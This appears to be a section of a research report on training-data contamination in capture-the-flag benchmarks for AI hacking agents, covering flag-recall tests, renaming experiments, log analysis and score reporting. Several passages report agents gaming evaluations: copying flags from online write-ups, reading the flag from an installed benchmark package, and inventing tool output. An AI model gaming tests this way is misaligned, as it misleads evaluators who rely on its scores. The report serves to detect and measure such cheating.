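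In a separate, more suggestive incident, the agent was working on one task when it used a website address from a second task and found the second task's flag there. If the address was not in the agent's prompt or files, it probably came from the training data. The researchers thought that the training data of OpenAI's GPT models probably included part of InterCode-CTF, but they called their evidence inconclusive. The models are now long out of date, but the check is still a reason to exclude any challenge that a model can solve from its description alone.

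In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on much newer models. They used 88 reverse-engineering challenges, 27 of them picoCTF challenges from InterCode-CTF and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. In reverse-engineering challenges, the player works out what a program does, usually without its source code. The models received only each challenge's description, with no files or tools. The table shows the reported picoCTF results, with counts calculated from the percentages.

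| Model | Complete flags | At least four characters in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.4% (2 of 27) | 25.9% (7 of 27) |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 25.9% (7 of 27) |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding model | 0 | 18.5% (5 of 27) |

On NYU CTF Bench, no model gave a complete flag, and none matched four characters on more than 2 of 61 challenges (3.3%).

The two complete flags that Opus 4.7 produced are the best evidence of memorisation in any of these studies, but the strength of that evidence depends on how easy the flags were to guess. A flag that ends in random characters is almost impossible to guess, while a model might work out a short phrase from a description that hints at it. Benkraouda and colleagues don't report which kind these were.

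The result for NYU CTF Bench doesn't rule out recall. A model that could state 5% of the flags would still have about a 4% chance of giving none in 61 tries. A memorised flag may also appear only after many samples. More importantly, a model could have trained on dozens of NYU CTF Bench write-ups and learned the methods without memorising the flags.

Benkraouda and colleagues see another possible sign of memorization in how the agents solved picoCTF challenges when they had the files. Only 6% of successful runs included disassembly or decompilation, the usual first steps in reading a compiled program, compared with 64% on NYU CTF Bench. But they also describe most of the picoCTF challenges as easy and based on source code. The missing steps are therefore weak evidence, since an agent that can read the source has no reason to decompile anything.

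The two challenges whose flags Opus 4.7 had memorized would be a good place for a tester with write-ups to start. Completion tests on several players' write-ups of these challenges could show whether the model has also memorized one player's wording or only the flag, which it may have learned from the benchmark's own files.

### What a four-character match is worth

The partial matches are harder to interpret than the complete ones. Benkraouda and colleagues count an answer as a partial match if it shares at least four consecutive characters with the real flag, but they don't state whether the standard opening counts. If it does, every answer in the right format would pass in the invented competition, because `demo{` has five characters. The usual opening of a picoCTF flag is even longer.

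The researchers seem to have excluded each flag's standard opening when counting partial matches. Models can easily reproduce the picoCTF format, so if the opening had counted, they should have matched nearly every picoCTF flag instead of a quarter of them. NYU CTF Bench flags also have standard openings, yet there were almost no partial matches on that benchmark. Alternatively, the models may have declined to answer most of the time, which would also keep the rate low.

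Four characters is a short match, even without counting the opening. A model that had never seen the puzzle "The Keeper's Log" might guess that its flag is `demo{light_the_lamp}` because the description mentions a lighthouse. That guess shares the nine characters `_the_lamp` with the real flag, `demo{mind_the_lamp}`. Many flags also play on the challenge's title or method. So the partial matches may be good guesses, and GPT-5 and Codex, which gave no complete flags, may have memorised none.

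Testing the model on new challenges by the same organisers would show how often guesses succeed. A simpler check is to compare each answer with the flags of other challenges in the benchmark. This would reveal matches on common words, but not matches on words suggested by a challenge's description.

### Renaming and paraphrasing the challenges

Benkraouda and colleagues also tested whether agents depend on recognising a challenge. They took the challenges each model had solved, changed either the name or the wording of the description by hand, and reran the agent with the same files. The table shows by how many percentage points the success rate fell.

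| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU CTF Bench, renamed | NYU CTF Bench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Codex | 5 | 5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

Renaming hurt performance far more on NYU CTF Bench, where the models recalled no flags, than on picoCTF, where they recalled some. The flag-recall results would suggest the opposite if a familiar name helped a model remember the solution. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that agents rely partly on surface cues but that most solutions survive the changes.

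Much of the difference may simply come from how challenges were chosen for the second round. Each agent attempted each challenge once, and only the challenges it solved went into the second round. Some of those successes were lucky, so the success rate would probably have fallen from 100% even if the researchers had changed nothing.

Suppose an agent faces 60 hard challenges. It always solves 12 of them, solves 16 half of the time and never solves the other 32. In the first round it solves about 12 + 8 = 20. If it attempts those 20 again, unchanged, it solves about 12 + 4 = 16, so its success rate on them falls from 100% to 80%. Now suppose it faces 27 easy challenges, of which it always solves 22, solves 4 half of the time and never solves the last one. It solves about 24 in the first round and about 23 of those 24 in the second, a drop of about 4 points. Chance alone would therefore produce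 a much larger drop on the harder benchmark than on the easier one, as in the table.

The real counts are small enough for chance losses to matter. GPT-5's percentages are consistent with 20 challenges, of which it lost 6 after renaming and 5 after paraphrasing. Codex's are consistent with 16, of which it lost 3 after renaming and 2 after paraphrasing. In the example with hard challenges, an agent would lose at least 6 of its 20 by chance about 14% of the time.

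Benkraouda and colleagues report no second run of the unchanged challenges, so nobody knows how many of the real challenges were borderline. But there is good evidence that agents' results vary a lot between attempts. Palisade's researchers saw agents solve a task in one run and fail it in another with identical settings. In their baseline test, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 53 with ten attempts at each.

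Other results from D-CIPHER, the agent framework that Benkraouda and colleagues used, also suggest that a model can fail a challenge on one attempt and solve it on another. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran D-CIPHER with three older models on 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges, allowing up to three attempts at each. It solved 68 of the 540 combinations of model and challenge, and had 1,501 failed attempts. The 472 unsolved combinations can account for at most 1,416 of these failures, so at least 85 came from challenges that the same model also solved, which is more than the 68 successes. Some of the failures were technical, such as a script that never finished, and newer models are probably more consistent. Even so, failing a quarter of previously solved challenges on a second attempt would not be surprising.

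The agents' partial progress gives another reason for doubt, because renaming had about the same effect on it in both benchmarks for both models. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages and measured the share that each run reached. After renaming, GPT-5's share fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on picoCTF and from 0.70 to 0.59 on NYU CTF Bench. Opus 4.7's share fell by 0.05 and 0.06, respectively. The paper describes almost no change on picoCTF and larger declines on NYU CTF Bench, which doesn't fit its own figures for GPT-5.

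Some of the drop may have causes other than memory. Organisers often hide a clue in the title. If "The Keeper's Log" were titled "Seventeen Steps", renaming it would make the puzzle harder for anyone. If the test environment allowed web searches, the new names might also have made it harder for agents to find a solution online.

A tester could separate these effects by running each challenge, including those the agent failed at first, several times in each form, original and changed. Tests on write-ups also need repeated samples. If a match found in one sample disappears when the tester changes the title in the prompt, the tester should first check how often it disappears with the true title.

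### Where the flag first appears in a run

Another way to test whether an agent remembered a flag is to find where the flag first appears in the log of a run. The agent probably solved the challenge if the flag first appears in a tool's output after an attack, but may have remembered the flag if it appears first in the agent's own reasoning.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, built a system called CTF-Abacus to do this on a large scale. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts. Language models labelled the steps in each log, and human reviewers decided the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning.

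The reviewers judged that the agent had derived 115 of these 127 flags, meaning it worked them out in its reasoning without running anything that displayed them. They classed nine as recalled from training, one as leaked from elsewhere in the run, one as a lucky guess and one as unclear. The table combines these judgements with the other flags. Milner and colleagues report recalled and looked-up flags as a single group of 17, so the figure of eight for lookups is that total minus the nine recalled flags.

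| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack that revealed it | 770 | 72.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no attack in the log | 151 | 14.3% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled it from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked it up in an outside source | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Flag recall was therefore rare in these runs. Far more flags came from challenges that exposed the answer without a real attack. This is a flaw in the challenge or its setup, and it would raise scores even for an uncontaminated model.

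The 0.9% does not measure the share of solutions that depended on training data. Under CTF-Abacus's rules, an agent that remembered a write-up's method and carried it out would seem to count as having attacked the target successfully, since its log would contain the right commands and a flag from the target. In "The Keeper's Log", for example, an agent might try a 17-place shift immediately because it had trained on a write-up, and its log would look like that of an agent that had worked out the shift quickly.

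Deciding whether a model derived or recalled a flag is also partly a matter of judgement, because a model can write out a plausible calculation for an answer it already knows. If the agent writes that it will shift each letter back 17 places and then gives `demo{mind_the_lamp}`, a reviewer can check that the calculation is correct but not that the model needed it. The reviewers had to rely on how each explanation read, so some of the 115 flags counted as derived could involve memory.

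In one InterCode-CTF task, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro was supposed to download a program and find the flag in its help text. The agent could not reach the server, and the local files it found were empty. It then described the challenge as "well-known" and stated the correct flag from memory. If the download had worked, the agent would probably have run the program and read the flag from the output, and the log would not have shown that it already knew the answer.

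A tester could create this situation on purpose by removing only the files that an agent needs. An agent that still gave the correct flag would have to know it, guess it or find it elsewhere. This repeats the flag-recall test in the agent's normal setting, where it might reveal flags that a plain question does not.

Agents also sometimes invent the output of their tools, which may reveal memorised text. Peng and colleagues describe how the developers of EnIGMA, another agent framework for CTF challenges, saw models write their thoughts, a command and the command's supposed result in a single reply, without running the command. This happened mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 38.4% of its runs on InterCode-CTF. Some of the invented results contained file contents or even flags that the model had apparently memorised, and Peng and colleagues cite a solution leakage rate of 14.1%.

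Invented output alone is not evidence of contamination, because a model can make up a believable list of files. It becomes evidence when it matches an arbitrary detail of the real challenge, such as an odd file name. A tester can treat the output as an unprompted completion and compare it with the real files and with published write-ups. A match with the files would suggest that the model was trained on the benchmark's repository, while a match with one player's terminal output, including that player's folder names, would suggest that it was trained on a write-up.

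### Finding the write-up during the test

An agent with internet access can find a write-up while it works, which may have the same effect on its score as remembering one from training. A lookup shows that the solution is online now, but it is no evidence that the model trained on it. The agent can also find write-ups published long after the training cut-off.

Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and instructed it to begin every challenge with a search, as human players often do. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench across the three models rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

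In the logs, they found 71 cases of what they call cheating. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a public write-up to solve the challenge. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it. The score increase amounts to 62 solved combinations of model and challenge, so the 71 cases could account for all of it. This comparison is only approximate, because the 71 are attempts and the agent might have solved some of those challenges without cheating.

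The prompt made lookups unusually likely, but agents also look up solutions without such an instruction. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of prompts that discourage cheating on hacking tasks, describes a run by Claude Opus 4.8 on a reverse-engineering challenge from GlacierCTF 2023. The agent spent about 37 messages analysing the challenge. It then noted that the work was getting complicated and that this was a known challenge, searched for it by name, and downloaded the organisers' write-ups. The solution script contained the flag. Before submitting the flag, the agent checked that its copy of the program was identical to the published one.

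The agent may have said the challenge was known because it recognised it from training, or because it read the competition's name in the task. Recognising a challenge is weaker than remembering its solution, but a tester who sees such a remark should check whether the prompt included the name. If it didn't, the challenge is a good candidate for a completion test with web access turned off.

Lookups are much easier to detect than memorised solutions, because a search or download leaves a log entry with an address and a time, while a remembered solution leaves no trace unless the agent mentions it. In one of the lookups that Milner and colleagues found, Opus 4.8 could not reach its target, as in the DeepSeek case, but this time the agent went to the organisers' public repository and found a write-up containing the flag. Without internet access, the same failure might have shown whether the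 model could give the answer from memory.

### Old competitions and live ones

Challenges from a competition in progress rule out both routes, because their write-ups don't exist yet. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025, pairing each of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The six pairs solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the older ones in NYU CTF Bench, and every pair did better on the benchmark.

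All three models had training data that extended into 2024 or later, according to their developers, while the NYU CTF Bench challenges date from 2017 to 2023. Contamination could therefore explain the gap, but difficulty could too, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

The paper compares difficulty using the weights that CTFtime gives to competitions, which are based on participation, results and votes. The average weight was 31.64 for the NYU competitions and 39.64 for the live ones, so the live ones were somewhat harder by this measure. But a weight describes a whole event and the teams that enter it, and it predicts agents' results poorly. All six pairs made the ranking at UIUCTF, which had the highest weight of the five, while two did not at CubeCTF, which had one of the lowest. Only one pair made the ranking at SekaiCTF, which had the second-highest weight.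 Organisers may also have changed the kinds of challenges they write since 2017, perhaps partly to make them harder for AI.

Lee and colleagues looked for contamination without changing the challenges by adding an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt. It told the agent to use no pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge and to rely on its own reasoning. With two of the models, the agent solved 35 of 360 combinations, down from 49. They take this as a sign that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success came from remembered solutions.

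That conclusion is too strong. A model can't solve a CTF challenge without knowledge from training, since that is also where it learned what a cipher is. The instruction may have made the agent more hesitant to use ordinary techniques. A model also can't reliably ignore a solution it remembers, so the test could miss contamination too. If the two sets of runs were independent, a difference of at least this size in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

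Benkraouda and colleagues raise the same problem of difficulty with EnIGMA's evaluation, which compared its results with those on challenges from after the models' training cut-off. Comparing results within one competition would reduce the problem. CSAW, the source of NYU CTF Bench, runs every year, so a tester could compare a model's results on the last edition before its cut-off with those on the first edition after it. The organisers, format and difficulty would be similar, though not identical. The write-ups from those two editions would also suit a likelihood test.

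## What does a positive or negative result say about one challenge and one score?

A test result should change a tester's estimate of the probability that the model trained on a write-up. The size of the change depends on the test's error rates and on how likely the tester thought this was before the test. Even a tester who knew that the model had trained on the write-up would not know whether the write-up affected the score.

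### From a test result to a probability

Suppose a player posted a write-up three years before a model's training cut-off, and copies now exist on a blog and in two code repositories. A tester might estimate a 70% chance that the model was trained on it, based on the date and the number of copies. A likelihood test flags 10% of members and 5% of non-members, which is slightly worse than the zlib test did on Stack Exchange posts. A completion test that requires a long exact match flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members.

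Out of 1,000 such write-ups, 700 would be members and 300 would not. The results would divide them like this:

| Result | Members | Non-members | Chance that the write-up is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood test positive | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| Likelihood test negative | 630 | 285 | 69% |
| Completion test positive | 35 | 0.3 | 99% |
| Completion test negative | 665 | 299.7 | 69% |

The same calculation works for any starting estimate if the tester uses odds, which are 7 to 3 for a chance of 70%:

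odds after a positive = odds before × true-positive rate / false-positive rate,

odds after a negative = odds before × (1 − true-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate).

A positive result on the likelihood test doubles the odds that the model was trained on the write-up. A positive result on the completion test, meaning a long exact completion, multiplies those odds by 50 and is therefore strong evidence. A negative result on either test multiplies the odds by about 0.95, which barely changes them.

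Repeating the completion test doesn't help much. Lowering the estimate from 70% to below 50% would take 17 independent negative results, and tests on one write-up are not independent, because a model that retained none of the wording will fail all of them. One negative result from a test with a 90% true-positive rate would lower the estimate to 19%, but no test comes close to that rate on ordinary web text.

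The starting estimate matters too. If an obscure write-up had only a 5% chance of being in the training data, a positive likelihood test would raise this to 10% and a positive completion test to 72%.

The 99% also depends on a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the matched text is a common piece of code that an untrained model would produce 2% of the time, the chance of membership is only 85%. To confirm a rate of 0.1%, a tester would need to test about 3,000 write-ups the model hasn't seen and find no false matches. Matches on random strings avoid this problem.

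### Chance positives from many tests

Testing six models on 40 write-ups, each cut in five places, takes 1,200 completion tests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, these tests would produce 1.2 false matches on average even if none of the models had trained on any of the write-ups. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 70%. Running one likelihood test per model and write-up would add 240 tests and, at a 5% false-positive rate, about 12 false positives.

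If the tester publishes only the single match, readers will probably treat it as 99% certain, although luck alone would often produce it. The tester should report how many tests were run, including the cuts that produced no match. To keep the chance of any false match across all 1,200 tests to 5%, each test would need a false-positive rate of about one in 24,000. A simpler check is to choose a new cut in the same write-up, before seeing any more output, and test whether the model matches that too.

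Agreement between the six models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six may guess the same phrase if many players would naturally write it.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, by Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), shows how much the choice of test can affect the result. They sampled 513 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and flagged 13.8% because a web search returned much of the question's wording along with the correct answer. When they had six models guess hidden parts of the same questions, they flagged 72.5% on average. In this second test, they flagged a question if the model either reproduced at least half of a hidden wrong answer or filled in one missing word of the question.

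The missing-word results are compared with a chance rate of about 0.002%, the chance of picking the right word at random from the model's vocabulary. But the rest of the sentence usually leaves only a few sensible words, so a model would succeed far more often than that on a question it had never seen. The 72.5% therefore can't be read as the share of questions the models memorised.

### From training data to a solved challenge

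People often move from "the write-up was in the training data" to "the score is inflated" as if it were one step. In fact there are four separate claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The write-up was in the training data | The developer finds it in the data, or the model produces a long match that contains arbitrary details |
| The model retained it | The model states its wording, method or flag without the files needed to work them out |
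| The model used it during the attempt | The agent acts on a detail before finding it in the challenge, or follows the published solution after the tester has changed the challenge |
| The attempt would otherwise have failed | Versions of the model trained with and without the write-up succeed at different rates |

A developer can find a write-up in the training data even if the model has retained nothing from it. A long completion is evidence of both membership and retention, but the model may have solved the challenge without using what it retained. Benkraouda and colleagues measured only retention when they asked models for flags without supplying any files.

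A model can also use a write-up without having trained on it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that models searched the internet for walkthroughs of CTF challenges during its evaluations. The best evidence that a model used a memorized solution comes from changing the task, as researchers did with Kimi K3.1.

Whether the attempt would otherwise have failed is the hardest to establish, because it concerns a model that doesn't exist. Suppose that a model would solve a challenge in 60% of attempts without the write-up and in 80% with it. If the write-up never turns a success into a failure, the share of successes that depended on it is

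(0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 25%.

So even if the tester could prove that the model trained on the write-up, remembered it and used it, three out of four successes would have happened without it. The share of successes that depend on the write-up is about 2% on an easy challenge, where it raises the success rate from 95% to 97%, and 96% on a hard one, where it raises the rate from 2% to 50%.

Outsiders can't train a commercial model twice, so they rely on weaker comparisons. If a less capable model that predates the write-up solved the challenge, the newer one probably didn't need the write-up. The newer model's success rate on similar challenges published after its cut-off also gives a rough idea of what it can do unaided.

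There is good evidence that a model can fail a problem that was in its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the training data of an OLMo 3 model. The model solved only 36.9% of the benchmark. Even if every puzzle it solved was in the training data, it failed about a quarter of the copied puzzles.

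Membership doesn't show that a model lacks the skill, either. A model that has memorised a write-up of "The Keeper's Log" can very likely also shift letters 17 places when the diary mentions 17 steps.

### Solutions in other words

A model can learn a solution from a text that shares almost no wording with the write-up. For example, another player may explain the same trick in a forum post, or a developer may have a language model rewrite thousands of solutions as training examples. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data among the material that can remain after a developer removes the exact benchmark questions.

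Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination. They count a training text as a "semantic duplicate" of a benchmark problem if the text poses the same task, poses a more general task that includes the problem, or supplies the insight needed to solve it. A paraphrased write-up would qualify, and so might a write-up of a different challenge that uses the same trick.

To find such texts, they converted about 260 gigabytes of OLMo 3's training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then used a language model to judge the closest matches for each problem. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

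The "at least one" figures also have a multiple-testing problem. The judge examined 100 or more matches per problem, and in a hand-checked sample it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs, though a second model rechecked the pairs it accepted. This makes little difference for MBPP, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. But many MBPP problems, such as flattening a nested list, are so basic that any large collection of code would contain solutions. Simple CTF challenges are similar, since textbooks describe the same ciphers and mistakes.

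Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much such texts help by training OLMo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, using either exact copies of the problems or rewritten versions. With either version, accuracy on the original problems rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose by about as much on the half left out of training.

A further experiment compared clean and contaminated versions of the same model, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that a success depended on training. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR problems, four for each of 125 originals. After ten epochs of training, three contaminated models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher than their clean counterparts on those 125 problems, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125.

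This was more exposure than a write-up would get from a web crawl. For OLMo 3, part of the gap on the other problems arose because the clean model got worse. The effect also varied by benchmark. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one set lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

Completion and likelihood tests are likely to miss training on translated or reworded write-ups because they depend on exact wording. A translator would probably leave the variable name `soggy` and the submission number alone, so a test aimed at the code could still find a translated write-up. A language model that rewrote the solution might change everything except the 17-place shift and the flag. If the training data is open, a search that also finds inexact matches can help. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes such a tool, lists 36 benchmark items that exact search had not flagged, and manual checks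 confirmed several as rewordings.

The update from the first example therefore applies only to whether the model trained on one particular text. A tester who asks whether the model trained on any account of the solution should start with a higher estimate and expect the test to detect a smaller share of cases. If the starting estimate is 90% and the completion test detects only 2% of cases, a negative result leaves the estimate at about 90%.

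### Does a remembered solution count as ability?

Some of what a model remembers from write-ups is ordinary expertise, so a tester should not necessarily discount it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that earlier access to an answer is contamination only if it lets the model reach its score through something other than the ability being claimed. Under that definition, whether remembering a write-up counts as contamination depends on which ability the CTF score is meant to measure.

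It is reasonable to argue that a score should include challenges a model solves from memory. Human players study old write-ups without penalty. Real attackers often use published weaknesses in software that its owners have not updated, so a model that remembers how such a weakness works could be dangerous without discovering anything new. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) suggests that extensive public research on browser weaknesses "effectively trains the models on the target".

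Evaluators already accept some outside knowledge. In its advice on preventing cheating, CAISI notes that full internet access can be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of what a model can do. It lets agents download a target's source code because human researchers often do. But it does not accept looking up the solution itself, and it considered its earlier Cybench instructions flawed because they didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

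Remembering a solution to one target doesn't predict success on another. For example, the string `demo{mind_the_lamp}` is useless outside its own puzzle. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* reports that niche targets without much public documentation have held out longer, although it expects this to last only a limited time.

In most of Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training on a benchmark's problems did little to improve scores on a related benchmark. This is weak evidence against transfer, because OLMo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark related to MuSR and could have improved without its score rising. Training on rewritten MBPP problems, however, raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%. A model trained on write-ups might similarly learn techniques that work on other challenges.

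The researchers also consider the objection that developers may aim to include every common task in training, in which case it might not matter whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones. They accept that goal as legitimate but reply that developers should state it, and that even very good coverage of known tasks may not equal the ability to solve new ones.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) frame this as a question of construct validity in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to represent. It includes predictive validity, which is how well the score predicts later performance. They argue that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right, and they recommend keeping some test items unpublished.

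A realistic estimate of hacking ability should exclude remembered flags, but it seems right to include remembered techniques. A model that remembers how to exploit a specific weakness can endanger systems that still have it. CTF benchmarks measure that danger poorly because the organisers invented most of the targets as puzzles instead of sampling them from software in use. To support claims about unfamiliar targets, the tester needs challenges whose solutions the model can't have seen.

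### Three ways to report the score

Suppose an agent solves 24 of the 40 challenges in an invented benchmark. Completion tests find convincing matches for write-ups of eight challenges, seven of which the agent solved. The tester can report the score in three ways:

| Report | Calculation | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with a warning | 24 / 40 | 60% | How often the agent solves these challenges, including any help from memory |
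| Affected challenges removed | 17 / 32 | 53% | How often it solves the challenges without a detected match |
| Affected challenges counted as failures | 17 / 40 | 42.5% | What it would score if it had failed all eight without the write-ups |

None of these is the score that the agent would have had without the write-ups. To see why, suppose that someone with full knowledge of the model could fill in the following table, in which "exposed" means that a write-up was in the training data:

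| Challenges | Number | Solved | Would have solved without write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, match found | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Exposed, no match found | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Not exposed | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 19 |

Without write-ups, the agent would score 19 out of 40, or 47.5%. The unchanged score is too high because it includes five successes that depended on write-ups. Removing the eight flagged challenges still leaves three of those successes, all on challenges where the tests found nothing. Counting the eight as failures leaves the same three and also removes five successes that the agent would have achieved without write-ups.

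The agent's score without write-ups could therefore be below the lowest score reported. If the agent would have solved only two of the eight challenges without help, for example, it would score 40%, not 42.5%. The Anti-Hack score uses the same rule and has the same weakness.

Perfect detection would not fix the other two methods. Removing all 28 exposed challenges would give 4 out of 12, or 33%, and counting them as failures would give 10%. Both scores are further from 47.5% than they were with imperfect detection. The exposed challenges in this example are easier, which is plausible because more players solve easy challenges and write about them, so removing them leaves a harder benchmark.

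It is also optimistic to assume that the test would find eight of the 28 exposed challenges. A completion test with a true-positive rate of 5% would find one or two. If it found two and the agent had solved both, the three scores would be 60%, 58% and 55%. These scores would be close only because the test had missed almost all the exposure, so a small gap doesn't show that the benchmark is clean. The differences between scores are also small compared with the uncertainty from having so few challenges. The 95% range is about 45% to 75% for 24 out of 40, and about 36% to 70% for 17 out of 32.

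The choice of method can matter much more. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. According to R&D World, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

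CAISI suggests discarding attempts with cheating visible in the logs if they are rare, and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. But rerunning a challenge does not fix memorisation, because the solution stays in the model. Leaving the affected challenges out of the score works best when the developer knows what was in the training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) omits the college-level CTF result for a model called cybermax because that model was trained on those challenges.

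A tester without such knowledge can report all three scores. A tester comparing several models should remove a challenge from every model's score if any model appears to have memorised it, so that all the models are scored on the same challenges.

The remaining 32 challenges should not be labelled clean. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form on which respondents can answer "unknown" and are asked to give the reason, such as that nobody outside the company can check. They reviewed 38 model reports and evaluation papers and found that only 5% fully described their controls against benchmark items in the training data. That figure is approximate because the two reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a document.
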